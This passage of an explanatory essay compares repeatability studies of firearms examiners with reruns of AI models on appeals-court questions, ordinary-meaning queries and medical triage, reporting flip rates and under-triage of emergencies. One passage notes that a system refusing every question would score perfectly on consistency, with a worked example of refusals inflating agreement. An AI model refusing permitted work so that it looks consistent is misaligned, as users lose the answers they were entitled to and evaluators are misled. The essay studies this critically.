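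A high Gwet coefficient can hide a serious weakness, though. If System B's six disagreements split evenly, it answered "emergency" three times in the first round and repeated none of those answers in the second. That failure lowers kappa but barely affects Gwet's coefficient. It is clearer to report how often the system repeated each first-round answer, which was 94 of 97 times for "soon" and 0 of 3 for "emergency".

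### What counts as the same answer

The researchers also recalculated agreement after merging some of the conclusions. They tried counting the three inconclusives as one answer, and they tried counting each leaning inconclusive with the definite conclusion it leaned toward. For nonmatching bullets, the counts give these results:

| Grouping | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa, one table | Kappa, examiner averages |
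|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conclusions separate | 64.7% | 28.0% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Three inconclusives merged | 83.6% | 51.9% | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| A merged with identification, C with elimination | 71.3% | 46.4% | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Merging the inconclusives moves the combined kappa from "weak" to "moderate" on a scale that Dorfman and Valliant cite from health research, even though no judgments change. The other grouping raises observed agreement but lowers the combined kappa, because it puts about 60% of answers into one category, which raises expected agreement even more.

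Weighted kappa keeps the categories separate but gives partial credit when two answers are close. With equal steps between conclusions, a change from inconclusive C to elimination counts a quarter as much as a change from identification to elimination. The calculation leaves out "unsuitable", which has no place on this scale. Among the remaining answers, the average change was 0.50 steps, compared with 1.11 steps expected by chance, which gives a weighted kappa of 1 − 0.50/1.11 = 0.55. Ordinary kappa for the same answers is 0.52, so partial credit makes little difference, because more than a third of the changes spanned at least two steps. Equal steps are also an assumption, since moving from C to elimination may clear a suspect's gun while moving from B to C may change nothing in a case.

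Evaluators of AI advice have to make similar choices. "See a doctor soon" and "see a doctor this week" probably lead to the same action, so they can count as one answer. "See a doctor soon" and "go to the emergency room" should not, even though both recommend medical care. A refusal resembles "unsuitable" because it has no natural place on a scale of urgency. Evaluators should fix the groupings before they see the results, because the grouping can change the verdict.

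Cautious answers can also make a system look more consistent than it is. A system that refused every question would score 100%. Suppose another system refuses the same 60 of 100 questions twice, answers the other 40 both times and contradicts itself on 10 of them. Its agreement is 90% overall but only 75% on the questions it answers.

Inconclusive answers have the same effect on error rates. In the first round, examiners made 20 false identifications in 2,842 conclusions about nonmatching bullets, or 0.7%. About 65% of those conclusions were inconclusive, and the researchers counted none of them as errors. Excluding them raises the rate to 20 in 981, or 2.0%. In their paper on the design, Monson and colleagues argue that "inconclusive" is the right judgment when the marks are insufficient. That is reasonable for a badly marked bullet, but as in the fingerprint study, knowing the source does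 not show whether the marks were sufficient.

### The researchers' published case

In *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) report average repeatability across bullets and cartridge cases of 78.3% for matching sets and 64.5% for nonmatching ones. They still point out that agreement exceeds chance, but their stronger argument is that many disagreements were between a definite and an inconclusive answer, and that examiners seldom reached a wrong definite conclusion. They call examiners' decisions "reliable and trustworthy" in the sense that identifications are unlikely for nonmatching items and eliminations are unlikely for matching ones.

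The bullet counts support them on direct contradictions. When examiners reached a definite conclusion about a nonmatching set both times, their two conclusions agreed in 516 of 523 cases (98.7%). They repeated only 2 of their 19 false identifications, so a second examination would have exposed most of those errors.

However, Monson and colleagues use "reliable" to refer to accuracy, which does not remove the inconsistency. Examiners repeated 514 of their 640 correct eliminations, or 80%, compared with about 90% for exclusions in the fingerprint retest by Ulery and colleagues. Nearly all the rest became inconclusive. That change matters to a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet, because an inconclusive answer, unlike an elimination, does not clear the gun.

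### Dropouts and volunteers

About 250 examiners volunteered and received packets, 173 returned at least one, and 105 stayed long enough to be retested. Those 105 repeated 64.7% of their conclusions on nonmatching bullets. The researchers never retested the 68 who left after starting, so the figure for all 173 is unknown. It would be about 59% if those 68 would have repeated half their conclusions, and about 71% if they would have repeated 80%.

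*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) estimates that the 173 examiners left 35.6% of the bullet comparisons undone. This estimate assumes that every examiner should have completed six packets, although the researchers who ran the study had asked only for as many as time allowed. Busy examiners may still differ from those who finished, or may have skipped the hardest comparisons.

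Khan and Carriquiry found some evidence of such a pattern in a study of palm prints. Examiners employed outside the United States were 18% of the participants but made half of the false identifications. They were also 29% of those who left more than half the test blank, compared with 19% of the examiners in the analysis. The evidence is weak because a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, and two of the four traits Khan and Carriquiry checked showed no such link. But it is a reason not to assume that missing answers resemble the rest. In AI tests, runs that time out or return an error need the same scrutiny.

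The entry rules may also have favored stronger examiners. The study's researchers had reported that participants had to belong to the examiners' professional association and work for a public employer. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts who had appeared in US court materials, and only 38% met both conditions. Dorfman and Valliant describe a looser rule, under which either membership or a job at an accredited laboratory was enough, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The study's researchers had warned that some selection bias was nearly unavoidable, because US law requires participants to give informed consent.

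Other firearms studies have similar problems. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 of them in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*. None had calculated in advance how many examiners and guns it needed, and none gave evidence that its examiners and materials represented real casework. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that examiners' error rates remain unknown. For the same reasons, the 64.7% cannot be applied to all examiners, but it still shows inconsistency among the 105. Examiners in general may be even less consistent if those who stayed in the study were better than average, although the deliberately difficult bullets would have made the 105 less consistent than usual.

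### The newer bullet study

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Noblis, the contractor on the fingerprint studies, have since tested agreement between examiners on a wider range of bullets. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (2024), Hicklin, Parks and colleagues had 49 examiners make 3,156 comparisons, including some of damaged bullets. The results varied so much with the gun, the ammunition, the bullet's condition and the examiner that the researchers advise against quoting any overall rate. For example, a study with more Glock 17 pistols, whose barrels leave less distinct marks, would have produced more inconclusive answers.

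NIST and Noblis then asked a group of firearms experts, including some of the researchers, to work out what the results meant for casework. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) separates contradictions from disagreements about whether the evidence is sufficient. If one examiner says "identification" and another says "exclusion", one must be wrong. Such contradictions occurred less than 1% of the time. Almost all other disagreements were between a definite answer and an inconclusive one, and the group argues that calling either side right or wrong would be an oversimplification.

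The group also warns against judging examiners by their errors alone. Most of those who made no errors reached fewer correct conclusions than average, because they answered "inconclusive" more often. Eighteen of the 49 examiners never excluded a bullet from another gun of the same make and model, though their laboratories allowed it.

The study shows what a second examiner might catch, although it did not retest examiners on their own decisions. No examiner reproduced another's false identification, and most false exclusions were not reproduced either. Each set went to at most four examiners, so the study could easily have missed shared errors. The working group unanimously recommended that a second examiner check every comparison. Only 12% of the participants said their laboratories always required a check by someone who did not know the first answer.

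## Appeals-court questions put to a model twenty times

Retesting a language model takes only minutes, whereas the FBI's researchers had to wait seven months or renumber the bullets. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three leading models of 2024 500 hard legal questions, including the Colorado one, 20 times each.

### Questions that had divided judges

Each question comes from a decision of a US federal court of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, where three judges usually hear a case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used only cases in which one of the three dissented, since a question that divides experienced judges is probably hard. They dropped very short decisions, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are difficult to summarize. They also left out disputes under state law, which can differ between states.

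OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into a summary of about 665 words, with three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The researchers instructed it to make both sides equally strong and not to hint at who had won. o1 also changed the names, because the published opinions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. Each question ended by asking the tested model to think step by step and decide which party should win, and a second message asked for a clear verdict. The researchers set the temperature to zero.

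The researchers measured stability as the share of a model's 20 runs on a question that returned the most common answer. They called the model unstable on that question if even one run named a different winner.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share of 500 | Answers matching the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

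The researchers tested o1 separately because OpenAI fixes its temperature at 1. To save money, they used only 50 questions, and o1 changed its verdict on 14 of them (28%, plus or minus 12 points). It was probably steadier than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o ran at temperature 0. Longer reasoning may explain this, but the researchers could not look inside either model to check.

Each model agreed with the courts about half the time. The paper reports that the small departures from 50% are statistically significant, with margins of error of about one percentage point. Those margins were calculated as if a model's 10,000 answers were independent, but the 20 answers to each question are mostly the same. Using the 500 questions as the sample size instead widens the margins to about four points, and none of the three models' results is then clearly different from 50%.

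### How many runs are enough

The label "unstable" depends on how often the tester asks. If a model gives its less common answer with probability m, the chance that n runs will include both answers is:

chance of seeing a change = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ − mⁿ

| Share of the less common answer | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |

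If a model gives the minority answer to a question one time in 20, twenty runs will miss it more than a third of the time, and five runs will miss it more than three quarters of the time. Claude 3.5 named the same winner in all 20 runs on 447 questions. On any one of those questions, it could still give the other answer up to about 14% of the time, the upper 95% confidence bound. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 matching runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

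The number of runs can also change the comparison between models. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a stability just under 100%, because only one or two runs differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 had no such cluster. With five runs per question, many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 would have appeared stable, and Claude's lead would have looked smaller.

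The label is also the same for a 19–1 split and a 10–10 split, although the flip rate is 10% in the first case and 53% in the second. An average flip rate avoids both problems, and more runs make it more precise without inflating it.

### Newer models

The models in that study are now outdated, and the closest follow-up on newer ones is smaller. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 split decisions, five each from the same US dataset, England and Wales, and Ireland. They tested 20 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models received only the facts and the legal issue, without arguments from either side, average stability ranged from 71% to 97%.

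These figures don't show clear progress. Claude 3.5 changed its verdict on 10.6% of questions, so its average stability was at least 94.7%, the figure if its answers to each of those questions split evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 95% or 97%, depending on how much reasoning it could do, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 89% to 93%. The comparison is rough because the cases, prompts and settings differed.

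Suttle and Lillis also gave the models an argument for each side, then repeated the trial with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. They conclude that order usually matters much more than ordinary variation between runs. But they compare the share of trials in which the winner changed, which measures disagreement between two runs, with the stability figures, which measure departures from the usual answer. It would be fairer to compare that share with the flip rate each stability figure implies, which is how often two runs in the same order would pick different winners. That rate is lowest if all the variation comes from a few questions on which the model picks each side equally often, and highest if every question varies equally.

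| Model | Average stability | Implied flip rate | Winner changed when order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 97% | 3–6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 93% | 7–13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 92% | 8–15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 28–40% | 58% |

Order clearly seems to affect Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, repeating the question in the original order might have changed the winner as often as changing the order did. This comparison is imperfect because the stability figures come from trials without arguments.

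Models can be very consistent on questions with agreed answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested several models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, asking each question five times. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave five identical answers on 92% to 94% of the questions. Five runs usually miss an answer that a model gives only rarely, so the true share of questions they always answer the same way is probably lower. Taking the majority of five answers corrected 18 of GPT-5's about 28 wrong first answers and didn't make any right ones wrong.

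Results on contracts are less reassuring. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 30 items from ten contracts. Its flip rates were 7% and 10% in two of the test's four conditions. It gave the same answer in all 12 responses for 25 of the items, but that answer was wrong for four of them.

Answers can also conflict when a user asks several related questions about one case. *Time as Structure* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for six facts that had to be consistent with one another, including a deadline and the number of days by which a claim missed it. Separate requests produced contradictory answers in four of seven cases. A single request for all six facts removed the contradictions, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four. A difference of one case means little, but the result gives no sign that consistency improved accuracy.

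### Is a changing verdict a fault?

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a difficult child custody case by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. Parties to a lawsuit are entitled to a decision that depends on their case. If the same facts and arguments can produce either winner, the outcome depends on something other than the case.

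On the opposing view, a verdict that changes between runs accurately reflects a case that could go either way. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, points out that when a question allows several legal approaches, some or all of a model's differing answers may be viable. Human lawyers might give different answers too.

The expert who read the conflicting answers found no unsound analysis, which supports the second view up to a point. In the Colorado case, the law required the restriction on speech to be no more extensive than necessary. The rule met this standard in the answers that favored the state and failed it in those that favored the lawyers, and either conclusion was defensible. The evidence is weak because it comes from one expert and the paper does not report the number of pairs.

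A coin toss is a bad way to decide a case, even when both possible rulings are defensible, because nothing in the case determines the result. The expert's reading suggests that the models have the same problem, because they weighed the competing interests differently from run to run although the case had not changed.

The second view also requires answers to vary more on harder questions. Judges had disagreed on all 500 questions, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on 447 of them, and it agreed with the courts only about half the time. A client who took its consistency as a sign of a strong case would have been misled.

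The models also tended to be unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500. That is more than the 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated (500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504), but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. Most of the variation therefore reflected the particular model. A dataset that included easy questions might show a stronger link between stability and difficulty, because all the models would probably be stable on those.

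A change of winner still matters because it shows that the model's reasoning did not settle the question. Whether it is a fault depends on the model's role, and in a judge it is a serious one. An adviser can properly say that a case is close, but each of these answers named a winner, so a user who asked only once would not have learned that the next answer might name the other side.

### Changes of wording

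People with the same legal problem rarely describe it in the same words. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such differences in wording matter when a model is asked about ordinary meaning, the way a typical speaker would understand a legal text. US judges often rely on ordinary meaning to interpret statutes and contracts.

The researchers took 138 insurance disputes from an earlier survey. In one, a car policy covers "accessories", and the model has to say whether that includes a GPS device damaged in an accident. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings, such as "yes or no", "no or yes", and "do you disagree with the following statement". They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token instead of sampling answers, so random sampling did not affect the results.

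All nine wordings led to the same conclusion in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, accounted for five of those combinations. On most of the other disputes, one or two wordings led GPT-4 to a different conclusion from the rest. Its counts imply that two wordings chosen at random would produce different conclusions about 31% of the time.

Some wordings, particularly those asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, were confusing even for people. Even without the four most disruptive wordings, the other five agreed in only 33% of combinations. Purushothama and colleagues warn that such sensitivity invites "prompt shopping", in which a party rewords a question until it gets the answer it wants.

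When asked "yes or no", three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes, so their answers were perfectly consistent but useless for telling the disputes apart. GPT-4 came closest to human opinion. With its decision threshold adjusted to fit the survey, it predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, whereas always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%.

The results are weak evidence of the size of the problem in current chatbots, because most of the models were small, several had no training in following instructions, and all had to answer without reasoning first. Suttle and Lillis offer some evidence on newer models. They had four models write arguments and randomly assigned each to both sides of the cases. The strongest writer beat the weakest in between 63% and more than 90% of their contests, depending on which model acted as judge. A judge should respond to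 better arguments, but a person who describes a case badly may also get worse advice.

### Judges who asked more than once

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has used chatbots to explore the ordinary meaning of words in two published opinions. The first was a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). The case concerned whether an insurer had to defend a landscaper in a lawsuit, and one question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". According to Colorado Lawyer (2026), a clerk asked ChatGPT what the word meant, and Newsom found the answer more sensible than he expected.

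In the second case, *United States v. Deleon*, a robber pointed a gun at a cashier but made no physical contact. The Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether the cashier had been "physically restrained", which would justify a longer sentence. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each. The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests* reports that the wording varied, but Newsom found that the answers consistently required tangible force, applied by bodily contact or with some device. That definition seems to favor the robber. The court still upheld the longer sentence because precedent required it, and Newsom agreed.

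Newsom's experiment was better than a single query, but ten runs per model can easily miss a less common answer. He also used the same wording every time and asked only for a definition. Models that define restraint as requiring force can still give different answers about whether a particular act qualifies.

Newsom also argued that the small differences were useful. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* says he suggested that they probably resemble those a survey of millions of Americans would reveal. A critic in The Volokh Conspiracy replied that nobody has given a reason to treat repeated answers from one model as a survey of many people.

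The critic has the better argument. According to the National Law Review, Newsom himself recognized that chatbots have settings that introduce variation. Lowering one of them, the temperature, makes the answers more alike without changing how anyone in the United States speaks. The spread of a model's answers could still help predict disagreement among people, but someone would have to check it against a real survey at each setting.

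### Using the variation as evidence

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) accept that models can be unreliable but argue that "model uncertainty can be measured". Courts could then rely on a model only where its answers are consistent. They propose that a party who offers a model's reading of a contract disclose the model, version, prompt and settings. The other side could run its own query, and the judge could require tests with different wordings.

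To show that sensitivity to wording varies by scenario, they recalculated results from Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar who had tested models on five contested legal scenarios, each worded 2,000 ways. They estimated that GPT-4.1's verdict changed on at most 1.8% of the wordings in one scenario, at most 3.0% in another, and 2% to 9% in a third. In the other two, it changed on between 28% and 52%. An average over all five would have hidden this difference. The estimates also depend on how the model's confidence is measured. For one scenario, one of Choi's two methods implied that the verdict changed at least 28% of the time, while the other implied at most 3.5%.

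Unlike the appeals-court study, Arbel and Hoffman's own experiment had a known right answer. They hid a clause that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, described a dispute that depended on it, and asked readers to choose among four possible outcomes. Across three contracts, lay people were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and six AI models 88%.

They then gave the six models 119 other contracts, one run per model. All six gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was correct on 87 of them (98%). On the other 30, where the models disagreed, only about 57% of their answers were correct.

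All six models missed the same five contracts, though their wrong answers did not always match. Each of the five hidden clauses reversed a usual market or legal rule. One of the first three contracts produced an even clearer failure. In 84 runs, the models correctly decided that a manufacturer could charge a customer for unwanted bottles. When asked what price it could charge, they chose the same wrong answer 81 times, so a court that repeated the question to measure uncertainty would have found almost none.

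Arbel and Hoffman's results support using disagreement as a warning in ordinary commercial contracts, where evaluators can compare it with what the parties wrote, but they don't justify the same confidence on questions that divide judges. In the appeals-court study, the models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time but with the courts only about half the time. A second model's agreement would therefore have reassured a client without making the advice much more likely to match the court's decision.

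## Health advice and errors that repeat

Many medical questions have an agreed answer, so researchers can check whether advice that stays the same is also right. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on 608 cases. Of these, 518 came from the US medical licensing exam, and 90 described real patients with rare diseases, many of whom had gone undiagnosed despite extensive testing. To see how much the answers varied between runs and between five prompts that called for different styles of reasoning, the researchers ran each model 100 times on every combination of case and prompt, at a temperature of 0.5, producing 912,000 answers.

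### Similar meanings and steady word choice

Shyr and colleagues scored repeatability in two ways. To compare meanings, they used a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for the closest match. The researchers averaged it over all 4,950 pairs of runs and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1:

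meaning score = (average cosine similarity + 1) / 2

Their other score measures how certain the model is about each next token. It uses entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all the candidates are equally likely. The researchers limited the model to the 30 likeliest tokens at each step, so the maximum is log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits:

word-choice score = 1 − average entropy / log₂ 30

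If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 88% and 12%, the entropy is 0.53 bits and the score is 0.89. With four equally likely tokens, the entropy is 2 bits and the score is 0.59.

For reproducibility, the researchers averaged the embeddings for each prompt and compared those averages across the five prompts. They also compared the average entropies.

None of these scores measures how often the diagnosis changes. Two long answers about the same patient can have similar embeddings but end in different diagnoses. Two prompts could get a perfect word-choice score for reproducibility while leading to opposite diagnoses, as long as the model was equally uncertain under both.

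The paper's best-known finding is that repeatability did not track diagnostic accuracy. The researchers could test this only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, because physicians in an earlier study had marked those answers right or wrong. Under four of the five prompts, repeatability scores did not differ significantly between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases. When the fifth prompt asked ChatGPT-4 to reason from symptoms, signs and laboratory results, its word choice was more consistent on the cases it had diagnosed correctly. Reproducibility was not significantly linked to accuracy by any measure.

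This is weak evidence that no link exists. The physicians had marked answers from the earlier study, not the 100 new runs. If ChatGPT-4 diagnosed a case correctly in 60% of runs, that case would still have a single label, right or wrong, which would make any link harder to detect. A link might also have appeared with a score based on the diagnosis alone.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. The system had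 to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

The researchers presented each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied by the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether there was a misleading remark about the symptoms (such as a friend saying it was nothing serious) and whether there was an obstacle to getting care (such as a lack of transportation).

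The most widely reported result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure is 33 of 64 responses about only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood).

| Emergency | Information given | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
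| Asthma attack | Symptoms and findings | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and findings | 5 of 16 |

The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The asthma result is alarming, but 52% is a poor estimate of the rate for emergencies in general.

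### One response per condition

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each condition once, in a new conversation, and report that "responses were not regenerated". The study therefore cannot provide a flip rate.

Without repeated runs, researchers cannot tell why two responses to the same vignette differ. If a system recommends the emergency department in half of all runs, regardless of the patient's race or sex, then two responses to versions that differ only in race or sex will disagree half the time. A reader could easily mistake that chance disagreement for an effect of race or sex.

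In the ketoacidosis case, when the message included laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of eight white patients and four of eight Black patients. If race made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 28% of the time. Across all the clear-cut cases, the researchers found no significant effect of race, but their data could not rule out a clinically important one.

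The design is better at detecting average effects, because each condition appears in many responses. In cases where two levels of urgency were reasonable, a misleading remark raised the share of responses with shifted advice from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). The researchers' statistical test almost ruled out chance as the explanation. Chance is an even less plausible explanation for the results for one suicidal patient, where a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

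Running every condition twice would have doubled the work to 1,920 responses and provided 960 pairs for measuring repeatability.

### A dispute over the format

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that the test resembled an exam more than a consultation. The prompt required a single letter from A to D, told the system to use only the information in the message, and told it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. They gave five other models their own version of the asthma case, 25 times with the letter format and 25 times with free text. These are the numbers of responses that recommended emergency care:

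| Model | Letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong every time it answered with a letter and right every time it answered in its own words. A tester who used only the letter format would not have discovered this, however many times they reran the question.

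However, the reply does not show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test that system because it was unavailable in their region. Two of the five models they did test recommended emergency care in response to the original study's exact asthma prompt, but only one of ten answers did when the researchers removed the exam instructions and asked each model twice. Across their own 17 scenarios, patient-style messages with no required format raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%.

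Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that a required letter cannot capture hedged advice. They argued that real patients would probably fare no better, because patients leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues answer that patients can also clarify what they mean in conversation, so nobody can infer the real rate of under-triage from a single message. That seems right, and it also applies to their own test, which used single messages.

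### Two descriptions of a brain bleed

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomized trial from the University of Oxford in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave about 1,300 people written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what they would do. Some participants consulted a language model, while others used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Participants who used those models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than the other group.

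In one scenario, the patient had a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Two participants described the symptoms in very similar messages. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The two messages in this pair were not identical, so the pair shows a failure of reproducibility, although people often cite it as proof that chatbots give different answers to the same question. Poor repeatability may also have contributed, but the pair can't show whether it did because each participant's conversation happened only once. Suppose a tester sent each message 100 times. If one always produced the emergency advice and the other never did, wording would explain the whole difference. If both produced it about half the time, chance would explain why the two participants got different answers.

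The distinction doesn't change the danger to a patient, but it matters to a developer. Lowering the temperature might fix errors caused by chance, but it would not enable the model to recognize a badly described hemorrhage. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the Oxford trial and the ChatGPT Health test, Ranji argues that real-world triage is the "litmus test" for these systems and that human clinicians currently do it better.

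### The same questions ten days later

In a newer study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put the same 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots twice, in early July 2026 and about ten days later. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written an answer judged whether it was clinically acceptable, meaning accurate, safe and urgent enough. They also judged whether each chatbot's two answers to a question would lead a patient to do the same thing.

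ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent in this sense on 94.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%. Outright contradictions were rare, with one from ChatGPT, three from Gemini and five from Grok. Because the researchers used the ordinary web versions, they could not rule out updates between the two rounds and did not attribute the differences to chance alone.

Xiao and colleagues stress that two consistent answers may both be unsafe. They do not report how often that happened, but it can be estimated from the number of unacceptable answers each chatbot gave in each round and the kappa between rounds. ChatGPT-5.5, for example, gave 18 unacceptable answers in the first round and 20 in the second, with a kappa of 0.78. Those figures imply that it failed on about 15 questions in both rounds.

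| Chatbot | Unacceptable first answers | Also unacceptable second time (estimate) | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 18 | 15 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 22 | 77% |
| Grok 4.1 | 39 | 28 | 73% |

The counts are approximate because no whole numbers reproduce the published kappas exactly, and two unacceptable answers may contain different mistakes. Even so, roughly three quarters or more of the failures recurred, whereas fingerprint examiners repeated only 30% of their wrong exclusions. The most consistent chatbot made the fewest errors, but its errors were the most likely to recur. A patient who asked ChatGPT-5.5 again to check a bad answer would usually have received another bad one.

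Some of these errors were serious. Fifty of the questions described emergencies. In the first round, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged eight, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged eleven.

### What disagreement between runs can detect

Rerunning a question can still help find errors that vary from run to run. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, using seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They registered their plan in advance. In one part of the study, they asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers disagreed.

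They then calculated how well disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. They also calculated how much accuracy rose when the models answered only the half of the questions on which they were most consistent.

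| Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy from answering half (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long patient records (LongHealth) | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 0.69 | 10.3 |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 0.58 | 4.9 |
| Where emergency patients go next (MIMIC-IV-ED) | 0.56 | 4.3 |

Disagreement between runs was most useful for detecting errors where the models' mistakes were arbitrary. On the patient records, answers from different runs agreed 94% of the time when the model was right and 77% when it was wrong. On the emergency department task, where a mistake can do the most harm, the figures were 83% and 79%, so wrong answers were almost as consistent as right ones.

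Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that disagreement between answers can be used to flag them for review, but agreement doesn't show that they are correct. They tested models that a hospital might run on its own computers, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently. However, rerunning any model will not reveal the errors it makes in every run.

The study also found that taking the most common of the ten answers raised accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. A majority vote helps when the right answer is the most common one and hurts when it is not. If a question has two possible answers and a model is right in 70% of runs, a vote over five runs will be right 84% of the time. If the model is right in only 30% of runs, the vote will be right 16% of the time. Losses on some questions can therefore cancel gains on others, though voting corrected most of GPT-5's few errors on the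 law school admission test.

### More consistent and still unsafe

Lowering the temperature can hide a problem without fixing it. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of symptoms in Japanese and asked it to choose one of ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. The 24 urgent cases paired six scenarios, including a sudden severe headache and a swollen face with throat discomfort, with different fictional patients. Harada ran each case repeatedly at temperatures of 1 and 0, describing the patient either in a short narrative or as a list of attributes.

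| Urgent cases | Stability at temperature 1 | Stability at temperature 0 | Under-triaged at 1 | Under-triaged at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative prompt | 44% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| List prompt | 46% | 93% | 99.7% | 100% |

Stability roughly doubled, but the advice remained unsafe. Self-care was the most common recommendation at temperature 0 for the headache, the swelling and a case of bleeding that would not stop.

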